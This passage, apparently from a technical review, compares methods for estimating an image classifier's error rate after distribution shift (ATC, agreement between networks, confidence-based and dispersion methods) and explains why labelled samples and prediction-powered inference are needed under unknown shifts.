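| iWildCam | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

Each of these figures is an average over many networks on a single corruption, so they are not directly comparable with those of Garg and colleagues. ATC came close to the agreement line on all three corruptions, but Baek and colleagues found that ATC did worse on networks with low accuracy after the shift.

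The agreements did not lie on a line for the tissue scans (Camelyon17) or the wildlife photographs (iWildCam). The line explained only 23% and 42% of the variation, respectively, compared with more than 97% for fog and snow. A user could have seen this poor fit without labels and distrusted the estimates. Baek and colleagues write that their method beat the others even on these two datasets, but average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam.

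The check relies on an observed pattern, which is not guaranteed and holds only for neural networks. With random forests and several other kinds of model, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

A builder with only one network can use copies saved during its training. The resulting error-rate estimates were off by an average of 2.19 points on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set and 3.61 points on a re-collected ImageNet test set, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 points for separately trained networks.

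### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence-based estimates on 197 shifts. Most were corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and seven were collections of skin images from other sources. The CIFAR training sets were deliberately unbalanced, with up to 100 times as many images of the most common class as of the rarest.

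A classifier trained on such data tends to be overconfident when it predicts common classes and underconfident when it predicts rare ones. One threshold for all classes can balance these mistakes on validation data, but not after the mix of classes changes. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate setting for each predicted class. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

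| Method | One setting for all classes | One setting per class |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| Average confidence, temperature-scaled | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC, temperature-scaled | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Ordinary ATC's error was close to what Garg and colleagues measured on corrupted CIFAR images four years earlier. Averaging several estimates gave an error of 3.09 points, which was not clearly better than the best single method in the table.

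Other measures were much harder to estimate than accuracy. The class-specific methods' estimates of precision, the share of predictions of a class that are right, were still off by 27 points on average. When the test images came only from the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, they reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, still too large for most uses.

Two other recent methods use the spread of predictions over the classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines this spread with confidence, using only the softmax outputs. The spread can reveal failures that confidence alone would miss. For example, if fog makes a classifier label nearly everything "boat" with high confidence, the mean MSP stays high, but the predictions are concentrated in one class.

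Zang and colleagues estimate the error rate from how much probability would have to move between classes for the softmax outputs on new data to match the class frequencies in the training data. On measured radar data, this beat the confidence-based methods they tested. However, it depends on the class frequencies staying the same. In the earlier example of moving from Herlev to a clinic, the share of abnormal cells falls from about 74% to 5%. If moving all of the probability for one image counts as one error, the method would estimate an error rate of about 69% there, even for a classifier that labels every cell correctly and with full confidence.

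### Attempts at both tasks

Some methods flag individual predictions as probable errors and use the share flagged as the estimated error rate. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses an ensemble in place of the missing labels and flags each prediction where the ensemble disagrees with the classifier. Self-training improves the ensemble by training it further on labels it has assigned to new images.

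If the ensemble were always right, this would solve both tasks. Otherwise, the estimated error rate is exact when the number of missed errors equals the number of false flags, the same condition as for ATC. Suppose the ensemble flags 230 of 1,000 predictions, of which 180 are errors, and misses 50 other errors. The estimate of 23% is exact, and 78% of the flags are correct. The estimate and the flags are useful together only if the ensemble is right on many images that the classifier gets wrong. A builder with such an ensemble should also consider using its labels instead of the classifier's.

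### Why no method works under every shift

Unlabelled images show which inputs now occur, but not how the labels depend on them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new scans show a kind of spot that was absent from the training data, and a classifier classifies all 400 as "healthy". The spots could be harmless or they could be tumours, and the labels of the other 600 scans would be the same either way.

The two worlds have the same images, logits, features and agreement between networks, but the classifier's error rates differ by 40 percentage points. Any method that doesn't use labels must give the same estimate in both, so it is off by at least 20 points in one of them. An error predictor has the same problem, because it gives the 400 scans the same scores whether the classifier's predictions on them are all correct or all wrong.

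Garg and colleagues proved in general that, even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, you can't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without an assumption that fixes how the new labels depend on the inputs. More unlabelled images therefore don't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about setting a separate threshold for each class in conformal prediction, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

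### Assumptions that restore an estimate

Either of two common assumptions makes it possible to determine the error rate without labels for the new data. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but each input keeps the same label probabilities. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the inputs within each class are distributed as before. The user has to know which assumption applies, because the two can lead to very different estimates for the same inputs.

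Suppose half of the validation scans show a disease. A spot appears on 90% of diseased scans and 30% of healthy ones, and the classifier predicts disease whenever it finds a spot. Its error rate on the validation scans is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 20%. Spots appear on 60% of the validation scans but only 36% of the new ones.

Under label shift, 10% of the new patients must have the disease, because 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.36. The error rate is then 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 28%.

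Under covariate shift, the probability of disease is the same as before for scans with a spot and for scans without one. In the validation data, 25% of scans with a spot were healthy and 12.5% of those without one were diseased. Since 36% of the new scans have a spot, the error rate is 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 17%. The classifier could therefore have become worse or better on the same unlabelled scans, depending on the type of shift.

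Under covariate shift, importance weighting of the validation images can estimate the error rate, but only if those images cover the new inputs. Heavy noise can produce images with no counterpart in the validation set. Garg and colleagues tested a version that weights by confidence instead, assuming that predictions at a given confidence are right as often on the new data as on the validation data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its estimates were off by an average of 10.20 points, not much better than estimates from average confidence.

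Theory can also give an upper limit on the new error rate instead of an estimate. For two-class problems, a standard result sets the limit at the sum of three terms:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + discrepancy between old and new inputs + λ

The term λ is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any single classifier in a chosen family achieves. It is large if no classifier in the family does well on both datasets, as would happen if the labels of many inputs had been reversed. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, shows how to train a classifier for which the limit no longer includes the old error rate, apart from a small tolerance. The limit still includes λ, though, and in general nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new data.

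Li and colleagues designed their tool for changes in scanner, protocol or site that leave the relation between images and labels largely intact. For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample of the new data to check the estimate.

### Labelling a small sample

Labeling a random sample of the new images gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate under any shift. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of labels. With 100 labels and an error rate of 23%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 15% to 31%. With 400 labels, it is 2.1 points.

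On average, an estimate from 100 labels would miss the true rate by about 3.4 points. At this error rate, about 60 labels would match ATC's average error of 4.25 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and about 180 would match its 2.53 points on ImageNet. Fewer than ten would match ATC on the unfamiliar varieties in Living-17. A labeled sample also gives a valid measure of the estimate's uncertainty, whereas a label-free method's average error on past benchmarks may not apply to a new shift.

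The labels can also be used to measure how well a confidence score ranks the new errors, which can't be learned from an estimate of the error rate alone. A sample of 100 would contain about 23 errors, so an error AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.05. That is small enough to detect a large drop in AUROC but not a slight one.

The sample must be random. Labelling only the inputs with the least confident predictions finds more errors, but the error rate on those inputs is not the rate for the whole batch.

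Estimating results separately for each class takes many more labels. Han and colleagues describe a procedure for setting the threshold of conformal prediction sets. If the sets must contain the true label 90% of the time in each of ten classes, with 95% confidence, the procedure needs 57 labelled images of each class before it can set a useful threshold for all of them. If one class makes up only 1% of new images, finding 57 images of that class in a random sample would take about 5,700 labels.

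The builder can also use new labels to train an error predictor. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) leave the old classifier unchanged and train a second model on part of the labelled sample to predict the classifier's errors. They use the rest of the sample to calibrate sets of possible labels, so the guarantee applies even if the second model is poor. With 100 labels split in half, the second model would have only about 12 errors to learn from, so the builder should check that it ranks errors better than the MSP.

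### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled inputs

Prediction-powered inference uses unlabelled inputs to reduce the uncertainty of an estimate from a small labelled sample. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend it to a wide range of measures, including AUC and the true- and false-positive rates. Applied to the error rate, their general formula becomes:

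estimate = error rate in the labelled sample + ω × (mean score on all inputs − mean score on the labelled sample)

The score can be any error predictor, such as one minus the MSP. Suppose a classifier gets 25 of 100 labelled images wrong, and one minus the MSP averages 0.14 on all 100 but 0.12 on the full batch of 10,100. The labelled images seem slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate falls below 25%. If ω is 1.2, it becomes 0.25 + 1.2 × (0.12 − 0.14) = 0.226, or 22.6%.

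The best ω is the slope of a straight line that predicts the errors from the score, and the user estimates it from the labelled sample. In large samples, the resulting variance is never higher than with the labels alone, even if the score is badly calibrated. With *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled inputs, the standard error shrinks by a factor of:

√(1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the errors. With 100 labels, 10,000 unlabelled inputs and ρ = 0.5, the standard error falls from 4.2 to about 3.7 points, equivalent to having about 133 labels. At ρ = 0.7, it falls to 3.0 points, equivalent to about 194 labels. With only 100 labels, the uncertainty in ω may reduce these gains.

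Zou and colleagues also prove that, for estimating the error rate, the score that reduces the variance most is the true probability of error given the input. An error predictor estimates this probability, so a better predictor can also give a better estimate of the error rate once a few labels are available.

This reverses the order of the two invented classifiers. The one whose confidence is always 0.9 has a constant score, so the unlabelled inputs add nothing to the labelled sample. Suppose the one with confidences above 0.98 has a confidence of 0.981 on every error and 0.999 on every correct prediction. The correlation is then 1, and 100 labels would give as precise an estimate as labelling the whole batch, because ω corrects the scale of the scores.

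The basic method assumes that the labelled images are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Zou and colleagues also give versions for when the two sets have different distributions of inputs, but these assume covariate shift, meaning that the probability of each label given the input is the same in both sets. Labels from one hospital therefore can't replace labels from another where the same image may get a different diagnosis.
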